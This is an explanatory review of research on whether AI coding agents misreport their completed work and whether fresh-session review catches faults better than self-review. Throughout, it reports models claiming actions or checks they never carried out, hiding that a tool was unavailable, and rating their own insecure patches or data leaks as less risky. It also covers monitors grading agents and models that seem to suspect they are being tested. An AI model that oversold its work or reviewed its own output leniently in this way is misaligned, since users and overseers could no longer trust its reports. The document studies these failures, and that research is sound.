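AI companies also test their models for false claims about finished work, and publish some of the results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a coding deception test that measures how often a model's final response misrepresents what happened, for instance by reporting an action or a check the model never carried out. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as the newer Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models a task that normally requires a search tool, but made the tool unavailable. Sol's final message failed to acknowledge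 this ten times as often as Astra's.

These ratios are weak evidence about everyday use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to provoke dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to prevent it. The ratios suggest that Astra is more honest than Sol under pressure.

To get closer to normal work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each tested model write a new one. A language model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded each tested model's behaviour, including its private reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.

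| Severity of the flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or higher | 0.135% (73 flags) | 0.063% (34 flags) |

The flags cover every kind of misbehaviour OpenAI tracks, including careless deletion and unauthorised use of passwords, so none of these percentages is a rate of overselling. But OpenAI lists overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical examples of low severity, so most overselling would appear in the first row. Astra's percentage in that row is about 200 times its percentage in the second, so how common the problem seems depends heavily on the minimum severity counted. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol, and this suspicion may have improved its behaviour. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer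 flags at severity 3 than Sol.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that newer models are more honest about their work. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The test probably used situations that invite dishonesty, since users would hardly have tolerated a model that was dishonest in two summaries out of three. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reads that model's system card as showing a clear improvement in honesty, especially when the model works as an agent. Newer models probably oversell their work less on comparable tasks, but most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

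### Why a low rate is compatible with frequent trouble

A rate of 1.8% is compatible with some users running into the problem constantly, because it is an average over all kinds of sessions. *SWE-chat* records whatever open-source developers are doing, including plenty of small jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of sessions involve long, hard tasks, and that agents severely oversell their work in 40% of those sessions and 1% of the others. The overall rate is then 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.8%, but someone who works only on such tasks would meet the problem in 40% of sessions. The study of 8,600 transcripts breaks its results down by model, not by length or difficulty, so it can't confirm or rule out this pattern.

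Large projects also give agents more chances to oversell their work. If a planning agent gives 20 jobs to separate workers, and each has an independent 1.8% chance of severe overselling, the chance that at least one does it is about 30%. With 50 jobs, it is about 60%. One false report may spoil the result if later work builds on it.

Much of what frustrates users wouldn't count as severe. The "additive approach" in Greenblatt's refactoring example probably meets the study's definition of overselling, but the judge might well not rate it as severe. The study doesn't measure cases where the agent simply did less than it could have.

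### Timing and second opinions

These studies measure what agents tell users, so none of them directly tests any of the three claims about self-review. An agent's report is related to how it judges its own work, but it might recognise a fault and leave it out of the report, or report sincerely on work it has misjudged.

No study compares an agent's verdict on its own code with a fresh reviewer's. The automated judges are separate models, but they check the agent's statements against the transcript and don't judge whether the code is good enough to accept. The reader in the study by Xu and colleagues is closer to a fresh reviewer because it hasn't done the work itself. Given the full record, it answered questions about as accurately as the agents did, but the questions were factual, and it didn't have to approve or reject anything.

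There is little evidence on when in a session agents overstate their work, either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich look only at the final message, and OpenAI's simulation grades only the last turn. In the study of 8,600 transcripts, the judge had to note where each misleading claim occurred, so the researchers could in principle check whether overselling becomes more common later in a session, but the published results don't include that analysis.

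At four points in each session, Xu and colleagues measured the gap between what the agents could answer and what a reader could learn from their reports. The gap was largest after the second stage, at 47 percentage points, and fell to 36 after the fourth, which doesn't suggest that reporting steadily gets worse. But the agents were doing a different kind of work at each stage, and in the last one they had explicit instructions to assess risks, which may be why their reports became more informative.

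## Experiments that show a model the same code as its own or as someone else's

In real transcripts, whenever the apparent author changes, the work changes too. An experiment can separate the two by showing a model the same patch in two conversations, once as someone else's proposal and once as its own earlier output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did this with code and with actions such as clicking links and sending emails. Models often rated a patch as more correct, or less risky, when it appeared to be their own. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

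These experiments have the same model judge the same patch each time and change only whether the patch is presented as the model's own or as someone else's. A model that has misunderstood a problem will probably misjudge solutions to it in any session, but that can't explain a difference between its judgments here, because its ability to solve the problem doesn't change.

### Three ways to ask for a rating

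Khullar and colleagues used three prompt formats. The table applies them to the caching fix described earlier, with shortened wording and invented ratings.

| Format | What the user writes | What the model's own turns contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | "Customers can see each other's data. Here is a proposed patch: (the patch). How correct is it, from 1 to 10?" | "4. The key still lacks the customer's ID." |
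| Same turn | "Customers can see each other's data. Write a patch, then say how correct it is, from 1 to 10." | "(The patch.) 8. This fixes the key." |
| Previous turn | First "Customers can see each other's data. Write a patch." After the reply, "How correct is that patch, from 1 to 10?" | First "(The patch.)", then "7. This fixes the key." |

The fresh-context format is a small version of fresh-session review. The previous-turn format resembles a user asking an agent to check the change it just made, and the same-turn format resembles an agent finishing its work by judging it. In all three, a rating of 1 or 2 means the patch is fundamentally wrong, and 9 or 10 means it should pass every test.

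In the previous-turn format, researchers can put any text into the model's earlier turn, including a patch that a different model wrote. This technique, called prefilling, let Khullar and colleagues vary where a patch appears independently of who wrote it. A test is on-policy if the model judges its own output, and off-policy if it judges work by another model or a person.

### What the models rated

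To test judgments of correctness, the researchers had models write patches for issues in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. They ran the projects' own tests to determine whether each patch worked, so the judgments in this part of the study could be checked against the test results. The researchers wanted plausible wrong patches, so they used only issues that a weaker model, with 70 billion parameters, had failed to solve. The results therefore describe relatively hard issues.

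To test how the model judged security, the researchers added code comments that seemed to come from the project's maintainers and steered the model towards a vulnerability, such as an unsafe database query or shell command. They kept only the patches in which the model had introduced the vulnerability. The model then rated the security risk or said whether the patch should be approved.

The computer-use tests included 200 fixed situations. Half were phishing or scam emails, and the rest were fake virus warnings, technical support scams and genuine system notifications. In a separate simulation, a model handled a company's email under threat of being replaced, and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Khullar and colleagues also used simpler material, such as multiple-choice questions and short stories about ethical dilemmas.

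They report testing ten models but name eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The most capable were Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and none came out after August 2025.

### Ratings rose most for code that failed

The table gives the AUROC of the ratings for the SWE-bench patches and the equivalent number of mistakes per hundred pairs of one passing and one failing patch. A tie counts as half a mistake.

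| Format | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

If the ratings follow bell curves of equal spread, d′ falls from about 3.3 in a fresh context to 2.0 in the previous-turn format and 1.7 in the same-turn format. Self-review was therefore both more lenient and worse at telling good patches from bad ones.

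AUROC fell because self-attribution raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that two passing patches get 8 and 9 in a fresh context and two failing ones get 3 and 4. If self-review added one point to every rating, both passing patches would still be rated above both failing ones, and AUROC would stay at 1. If it added four points to the failing patches only, they would get 7 and 8. One of the four pairs of a passing and a failing patch would then be tied, and AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.88.

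This is direct evidence that a fresh reviewer can be more accurate, not just harsher, but it is limited. The AUROC values seem to come from a single pair of models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the paper is inconsistent about which one was the judge. A value of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a model that reads a patch without running it. The researchers published average ratings for many combinations of judge and author, and a reader noticed that almost every judge had rated GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. That is odd if the ratings track correctness almost perfectly, unless GPT-5 really did write worse patches for these issues.

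In one setting of the security tests, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with a planted vulnerability when the patch appeared to be its own. This also supports the claim that self-review is more lenient, but it doesn't show whether self-review is worse at telling safe patches from unsafe ones, because every patch in the test was unsafe.

In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

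Khullar and colleagues varied the number of tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning when judging the security of code. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, but not consistently. The researchers suggest that the extra text made the whole exchange less typical of what the model itself would have produced.

The bias was weaker and less consistent outside code and computer use. For essays on ethical questions, which the models hadn't written themselves, the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, models more often favoured essays presented as their own, but the table, as labelled, shows only three of ten models doing so on average, while the other seven became more critical.

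### Saying "you wrote this" has little effect

Khullar and colleagues distinguish two ways to attribute a patch to a model. Explicit attribution states in the prompt who wrote the patch, while implicit attribution only places the patch in the model's own turn.

To test whether naming the author changes a model's ratings, the researchers kept an insecure patch in the user's message and changed only the statement about who wrote it. They told the model that it had written the patch, that a different model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average risk ratings under these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The ratings fell well below this range when the patch instead appeared in the turn of the model that had written it.

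This result rules out a simple form of favouritism in which the model learns that the work is its own and scores it higher. A reviewing subagent probably won't be much more lenient if it is told in its task message that the same model wrote the patch. But the experiment changed only the name of the author, so it doesn't show that a reviewer can safely read the author's reasons for thinking the patch is correct.

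### The effect is strongest for a model's own output

Placing a patch in a model's earlier turn led to large increases in ratings mainly when that model had actually written the patch. Khullar and colleagues tested many pairs of models, and when they put one model's patches in another model's earlier turn, the ratings often rose only a little or not at all.

This is a problem for anyone who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples. In the SWE-bench test, both self-review formats had an AUROC of 0.99 off-policy, the same as in a fresh context. A developer who relied on this result would expect about one mistake per hundred pairs, but would get 8 or 11, depending on the format, once the model started reviewing its own patches. The developer might also set the approval threshold too low, because failing patches got higher ratings in use than in the test.

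The bias doesn't always require the model to have chosen the action. Ratings still shifted in the computer-use situations, although all 200 were off-policy. In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, experimenters forced models to click a phishing link, and the models then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

It isn't clear how a model's own patches produce this effect. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their output in some way. If so, they can't readily report it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models directly which code was their own, and their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. A model's own text could still affect its later ratings even if the model can't identify it.

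Prefilled turns may also contain accidental clues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes test software that added stray formatting tags to the assistant's messages. On some datasets, removing the tags significantly changed how often models claimed to have written the text. Such clues could make another model's patch look foreign for reasons unrelated to its content, and so exaggerate the difference between on-policy and off-policy tests. The paper also found that some models were more likely to claim successful SWE-bench runs as their own than failed ones, so a model's judgment of whether it wrote something may partly depend on how good the work looks.

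### In a fresh context, models show little favouritism

The pairings of judge and author also suggest that a fresh reviewer does not have to be a different model. After publishing the study, the researchers compared how models rated their own patches and other models' patches in a fresh context, and found little sign that they were more lenient towards their own. The favouritism appeared when the patch was in the model's own turn.

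Reviewers' general strictness also mattered more than favouritism in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI-written research papers. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) each scored papers that all three had produced. Codex gave every agent's papers their lowest scores and Kimi Code gave them their highest, with an average difference of 2.8 points. Kimi Code still gave its own papers a lower average score (5.0) than Claude Code's (6.2) or Codex's (5.7).

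This suggests that the same model in a fresh session avoids most of the leniency, and that a different model may reach a different verdict mainly because it is stricter or more lenient towards everyone's code. The same model may still be a worse reviewer than another, because it may lack the knowledge to see its own mistake, and a fresh session wouldn't supply that knowledge.

### The self-correction blind spot

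*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), an earlier set of experiments, also compared identical text in two positions, but tested whether a model corrects an error instead of asking it for a rating. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user's message contained only the question, and the model's reply began with the wrong answer and the model continued from there.

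Tsui calculates the blind spot from the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (share right when the error is in the model's own turn ÷ share right when it is in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means that the error's position makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4 could clearly answer the very easy questions, since it reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message. When the error was in its own turn, it did so 42.7% of the time, which gives a blind spot of 57%. Its average blind spot over three sets of questions was 41.4%.

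Most companies don't let outsiders write the start of a model's reply, so Tsui mainly used open models. The 14 open models without built-in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives average accuracy for each set of questions and the result of adding "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
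|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 maths problems with real model errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The added word reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although it contains no information about the error. Tsui also reduced a small Llama model's blind spot by 76.0% by fine-tuning it on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which included a mistake and its correction. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B recovered from errors in its own turn 11.7% of the time with thinking switched off and 84.3% with it on.

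Tsui also changed the behaviour of two small models without altering the text. He measured the average difference in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) between errors in its own turn and errors in the user's. Subtracting that difference while the model read an error in its own turn made it respond more as if the user had made the error. On the school maths problems, this raised the Llama model's accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, still well below the 65.2% it reached when the error was in the user's message.

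The 64.5% comes from planted errors, often ones the model wouldn't have made, so it doesn't estimate how many mistakes an agent overlooks in practice. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. He treats this as a lower bound on how many of their own errors they knew enough to catch. The other cases are ambiguous, because a model that still gets a question wrong may not know how to solve it.

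Tsui's results seem to conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues. Tsui found a large gap with off-policy errors, and reasoning nearly eliminated it. Khullar and colleagues found a largely on-policy effect that more reasoning didn't reliably reduce. But the tasks were different. Tsui measured whether models corrected themselves without being asked to check anything, while Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked models for a rating. A model that corrects itself while reasoning could still rate the finished patch too highly.

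### The same wrong claim under different labels

One gap between the two studies is whether a model will point out its own error when asked to check. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested this by planting a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asking the model to check that reasoning for mistakes. In some versions, they also added an exact copy of the claim labelled as a user message, tool output or a memory block entry.

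The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each. In ten of them, at least one of the new labels produced a statistically significant increase, of 23 to 93 percentage points, in how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the wrong claim in 53.3% of maths problems when the claim appeared only in the reasoning, and in 93.3% when a copy also appeared in a user message.

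Chen and colleagues tested whether a second copy of the claim helps just by drawing attention to it. They repeated the claim inside the reasoning of a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. This raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, compared with 46.7 points for a matching copy in the memory block. Warning the same model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 16.7% to 3.3%. As with the statement "you wrote this", changing the instructions had much less effect than changing where the text appeared.

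However, the final answers barely changed. The models often worked out the right result without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but didn't treat it as something they could single out and reject. A reviewer that notices a fault but doesn't report it is of little use to someone who wants to know what is wrong with a patch. But failing to report a fault doesn't prove that the reviewer couldn't find it, any more than the omissions in the reports of Greenblatt's agents did.

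Chen and colleagues chose problems on which the models had already failed to correct the claim without an audit, so the increases show what can happen in such cases but not how common such cases are. The problems were in arithmetic and logic, and the researchers leave debugging code to future work.

### A test that found no defensiveness

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing and found little or no such bias. Models wrote texts under simple rules, such as including a certain word or using only capital letters. A program identified drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without breaking another rule. The researchers then offered the edit to the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, and to a different model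 in a new conversation.

Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote the code rejected 15.3% of these valid fixes, and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point difference was within the range of chance, and if anything the models that wrote the code were slightly more willing to accept corrections. In an early pilot, only telling a model "you wrote this" also made almost no difference, which agrees with the results on explicit attribution.

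The researchers acknowledge that the fresh reviewer was always a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of authorship from each model's general strictness. Author models from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of the fixes, while the fresh reviewers' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. The sample was also too small to rule out an effect of less than about 13 percentage points.

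Even if the result holds, it needn't contradict the other experiments. Guey and Bougault showed the model that wrote the text a specific correction and asked for a decision, whereas a self-reviewing agent has to find the fault first, which is harder than accepting a good fix. The result suggests that models don't stubbornly defend their work, and that an agent will usually accept a valid finding from a fresh reviewer. However, the texts were short, the rules were mechanical, and none of the four models was among the strongest available.

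### Exchanges of one or two turns

All of these experiments used short exchanges. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, the model received the relevant code, wrote a patch in one attempt and rated it immediately or one turn later. It didn't search the project, run tests, abandon a first attempt or lose part of its history to compaction. The researchers say they don't know how the bias behaves in long sessions. A long session could strengthen it by adding more of the model's own text in favour of the patch, or weaken it by adding test failures that the model can't easily ignore.

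The experiments therefore can't show whether an agent's standards fall as it works, because they compare the two kinds of review at a single point, near the start of what would be a normal session. The few results on timing cover one additional turn and are inconsistent. In the SWE-bench test, the model made slightly fewer mistakes when ordering patches one turn after writing them than in the same turn (8 per hundred pairs instead of 11). But approval of insecure patches rose most in the previous-turn format. When Chen and colleagues delayed their intervention by one turn in a test with a Llama model, moving the wrong claim to the memory block raised the rejection rate by 93 points instead of 87.

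The models tested are also at least a generation old. Some newer models oversell their work less in their developers' own tests, and the bias may have shrunk too. But a model can become more honest about the faults it notices without getting better at noticing faults in code from its own turn. Repeating the three formats with current models would show whether the bias has shrunk, provided that each model judges patches it wrote itself.

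## Experiments that compare same-session review with fresh-session review

A rating from 1 to 10 is only a small part of a code review, because the reviewer usually has to find faults and describe them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model does this better in a new session than in the one that produced the work. The first version, from March 2026, reported a clear advantage for the new session, but most of that advantage disappeared after Song audited the records and revised the analysis. Song is the only author, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

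### Thirty artifacts with 150 planted errors

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each artifact. One error changed a comparison in a function that counts business days, so that it counted Saturday as a working day. Another changed a tutorial to use the same key for signing two kinds of login token.

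Opus also did the reviewing, under four conditions.

| Review | What the reviewer was supposed to have | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | Only the artifact | Find errors, with five things to check |
| Fresh review with the request | The artifact and the prompt that produced it | The same five checks |
| Self-review | The whole conversation that produced the artifact | The same as the fresh review |
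| Second self-review | That conversation and the first self-review | Check again, especially the parts not mentioned before |

Each condition ran three times on every artifact, for a total of 360 reviews. A program compared the reported faults with the list of planted errors and accepted a match if the location and wording were close enough. Any other reported fault counted as a false alarm, even a real one that Opus had introduced by accident.

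The average fresh review reported 4.5 faults. Of these, 1.4 matched a planted error and 3.1 did not, and the review missed 3.6 of the five planted errors. The scores follow from these counts:

- precision = 1.4 ÷ 4.5, or about 31%
- recall = 1.4 ÷ 5 = 28%
- F1 = 2 × 1.4 ÷ (2 × 1.4 + 3.1 + 3.6), or about 29.5%

The published F1 is 28.6% because Song calculated F1 for each review separately and averaged the scores. Even the best of the four conditions missed almost three quarters of the planted errors.

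### What changed in the revision

The first version reported an F1 of 28.6% for fresh review and 24.6% for self-review, with a p-value of 0.008. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. But this test used only the first of the three runs. The table shows the F1 for each run, which *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) later reported.

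| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average, first version | Average, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Self-review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Fresh review with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 21.7% |

Fresh review came first only in run 1. The first version of the paper claimed that the ranking was the same in all three runs, which the table contradicts. Two fresh sessions had reviewed drafts of the paper and found 25 errors between them, including invented names in the references, but the published text still contained this claim.

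The third self-review run, which Song excluded, has a more serious problem. Song ran the reviews from a Claude Code session, which wrote the findings into result files. In this run, 92% of the fault descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote those files, so they may not be what a reviewing session produced. The other Opus reviews have no raw output either, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song describes these records as unverified rather than clean.

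With that run removed and the remaining runs included in the test, fresh review's advantage over a single self-review is 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.26, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The excluded run was self-review's worst, so dropping it narrowed the gap. But even with the run included, the advantage would not have been significant after the later paper's correction for making nine comparisons. Fresh review is still significantly better than a second self-review, with a corrected p-value of 0.004 in the revised paper and 0.011 in the later one.

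The revised figures also don't support the claim that self-review is more lenient, since a lenient reviewer would report too little. Self-review found slightly more of the planted errors than fresh review did (28.3% against 27.1%) and raised more false alarms, with a precision of 26.2% against 31.5%.

Fresh review and self-review also differed in whether the reviewer could see the user's request. The fairest comparison is between self-review and fresh review with the request, since both reviewers could see it. Fresh review did worse, at 23.8% against 27.1% for self-review. If the conversation itself made reviews worse, removing it while keeping the request should have helped.

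Fresh reviews and self-reviews also did not miss noticeably different errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by taking all the errors that at least one of them found and calculating the share that both found. Two fresh reviews of the same artifact overlapped by 52.2% on average, and a fresh review and a self-review by 59.9%. Changing the model made more difference. Fresh reviews by Opus overlapped with reviews by GPT-5.4 by only 46.1%. In run 1, one fresh review from each model together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Opus found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer.

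### Why a second look scored worse

The remaining advantage over a second self-review is weak evidence about the effect of sessions, because the prompts were different. In the second self-review, the model was thanked, told that something might have been missed, and asked to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. A reviewer that follows this instruction moves on from the faults it has already found to weaker candidates.

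Adding a second review can also lower F1 when both reviews run in fresh sessions. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had the same 30 artifacts reviewed twice in fresh sessions, the second time with no knowledge of the first review, and pooled the findings. Recall rose from 53% for a single fresh review to 62%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per artifact, and F1 fell from 37.6% to 26.3%.

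Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which penalised the pooled list for reporting the same error twice. Without that penalty, F1 calculated from the average counts still falls from about 41% to about 35%. The pooled condition had only one run, but the drop is large. Asking a model to review again seems to produce more false alarms, whether in the same session or a fresh one.

### Language and the scoring program

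The first version of *Cross-Context Review* describes the self-reviews as Korean and the fresh-session reviews as English. The later audit found that the languages were more mixed. In run 1, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while the other conditions' reviews were mostly in Korean.

The scoring program looked for Korean keywords in the findings, so it may have missed correct findings written in English, which would have made fresh review look worse than it was. The program also counted a finding as a match if it named the right line, even if the description was wrong. A reviewer that cites more line numbers could therefore score better without understanding more. Song did not check the program's matches by hand, so the net effect of these errors is unknown.

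The program has a large effect on the scores. For *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song improved how it handled Korean word endings and gave all reviewers Korean prompts. The F1 of a single fresh review rose from 28.6% to 37.6%, which Song attributes to the program. That nine-point rise is six times the gap between fresh review and self-review. A study with this much measurement error can't detect a small advantage or rule out a moderate one.

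### Did the self-reviewer see its own work?

A more basic doubt about the self-review condition comes from how Song ran the reviews. All 360 used the Claude Code tool that starts subagents, and Song describes each one as having its own context window with nothing carried over. Such a subagent doesn't have the earlier conversation in its own turns. It can see that history only if someone pastes it into the task message, which the model receives as a message from the user.

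The later paper instead describes the self-reviews as taking place in the session that generated the artifact. The two descriptions can't both be right if "session" has its usual meaning. Song did not record the prompts these reviewers received, so the records don't show which is correct.

The planted errors cause a related problem even if the sessions were real. Opus wrote a clean artifact, and a different session added the errors, so the faulty version was never the model's own output in the original conversation. If that conversation was left unchanged, the reviewer had the clean version in its own turn and the faulty one in the user's message, and could have found all five errors by comparing them. It found about 1.4, so either it had no clean copy or it didn't compare the two.

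If the history was pasted text, the experiment compared two fresh reviewers, one with more background than the other. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias when the work was in the model's own turn, which would not be the case here. The 1.5-point gap would therefore not be evidence against the bias, and the larger gap in the first version would not have been evidence for it.

The result would still be somewhat useful to a developer who wants to give a reviewing subagent the transcript of the work, because it suggests that the transcript doesn't greatly harm the review.

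### The same judge with and without the conversation

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), an older study of essays, offers a cleaner comparison. GPT-3.5 played both an author and a judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author revised it. A second judge, with the same model and instructions, scored each version without seeing the conversation. Three people also rated each version, and none of them saw more than one version from the same series. The researchers started from 23 essays and repeated the experiment with GPT-4.

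The GPT-3.5 judge that saw the conversation history scored the revised essays much higher than people did, and its scores stayed high when the human ratings fell in the last round. The GPT-3.5 judge that didn't see the history gave scores close to the human ratings. The two judges differed only in the history they saw, so the history must have caused the inflation. GPT-4 inflated its scores less.

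Pan and colleagues varied whether the author and the judge could see one earlier round or three. The inflation appeared when both saw the same number of rounds, even if that was only one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge and the human raters was no longer statistically significant, so more text alone was not enough to produce the effect.

This is good evidence that a shared history can make a judge more lenient, but the situation differs from self-review of code. The judge had asked for changes and seen the author make them, which is a natural reason to raise a score. It could also see its own earlier scores. The study compares average scores, so it doesn't measure whether the judge became worse at distinguishing good essays from bad ones. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than the models that now run coding agents.

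### How much depends on the question

The second self-review in Song's study differed from the first partly in what the prompt asked for, and a test from March 2026 suggests that such differences can matter a great deal. *The Bug That Shipped*, a Vagabond Research post by an author who writes as KatanaLarp, describes how five models wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed it in the same session. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, all with extended reasoning. The post reports over 3,000 trials in its main text and over 3,700 in its methods notes, where the author adds that data collection was still under way.

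Each task could easily lead to a fault that appears only when the code runs at scale. One task was to write a function that retries a failed request to another service. The models typically made it wait one second, then two, then four between attempts. If the other service goes down, thousands of clients using this code retry at the same moments, which can keep it from recovering. The standard fix is to add a random delay. In open-ended self-review, the models identified the problem 4% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

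The models did worse with a program that runs scheduled jobs. If a company runs two copies of it, every job runs twice, and customers may pay twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this in self-review, and the fifth did so 8% of the time. The models caught about 13% of the faults that depend on how the code is deployed. When asked directly about the danger, they explained it correctly every time.

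However, the direct questions contained much of the answer. The post summarises them as asking what could break in production, but its examples are much more specific, such as what happens when 1,000 clients call the function at once, or when two copies run behind a load balancer (a program that divides traffic between servers). A developer who knows to ask about two copies has already found most of the problem. The 100% result therefore shows that the models can work out the consequences of a situation named in the question, but not how often they would think of that situation if asked a general question about production.

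The test also includes no correct code, so a model that warned about double payments even when the program had a safeguard against them would still score 100%. Whether some of these omissions are faults depends on how the user plans to run the code, which the short task descriptions may not make clear. This is one author's unreviewed work, though the author has published the prompts, responses and scoring scripts.

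KatanaLarp argues that the gap has nothing to do with context, because the models reviewed their code in the session that produced it. But no fresh session got the same open-ended question, so the test can't show whether the history helped, did harm or made no difference. It does show how easily a developer could misread such a comparison. Someone who asks the old session for "any concerns" and a new one what breaks under heavy load may credit the new session, rather than the better question, for the faults it finds. Greenblatt's agents, which admitted gaps once he asked about them, fit the same pattern.

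### Fresh reviewers and real failures

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how the question put to a reviewer affects its judgment, using patches whose mistakes were the agents' own rather than planted. Three models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. A new session of the same model then received the task and the patch, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read the code but not run it. In another version, the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

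| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate, standard review | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

These fresh reviewers were badly overconfident, and in the standard review they could hardly tell working patches from failing ones. Reviewing without the session history was not enough to make them good judges.

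Telling the models to find bugs lowered their estimates, but the effect differed by model. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so it became stricter without getting better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.5 did get better at this, lowering its estimates by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failing ones. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern, with drops of 5 and 18 points. With so few working patches, neither of these two improvements is statistically significant.

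One patch was supposed to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The standard reviewer judged the one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that was looking for bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Both reviewers were new sessions of the same model, so the difference can't be due to the session.

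Kaddour and colleagues did not have the original sessions review their own patches, so their study doesn't show whether self-review would have been even worse. The fresh reviewer tested by Khullar and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.99 on SWE-bench patches, but in the Kaddour study the same kind of review, with newer models and harder tasks, reached at most 0.58 with the standard question. A fresh reviewer that is barely better than guessing can't be much more accurate than a self-reviewer, unless the self-reviewer is worse than guessing.

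### The case for greater accuracy

The main evidence that a fresh reviewer is more accurate, not just harsher, is the SWE-bench test by Khullar and colleagues. It is the only experiment described so far that uses mistakes the model made naturally, has an independent answer key, and actually varies whose turn contains the patch. The effect was substantial, but it seems to come from one pair of models and very short exchanges.

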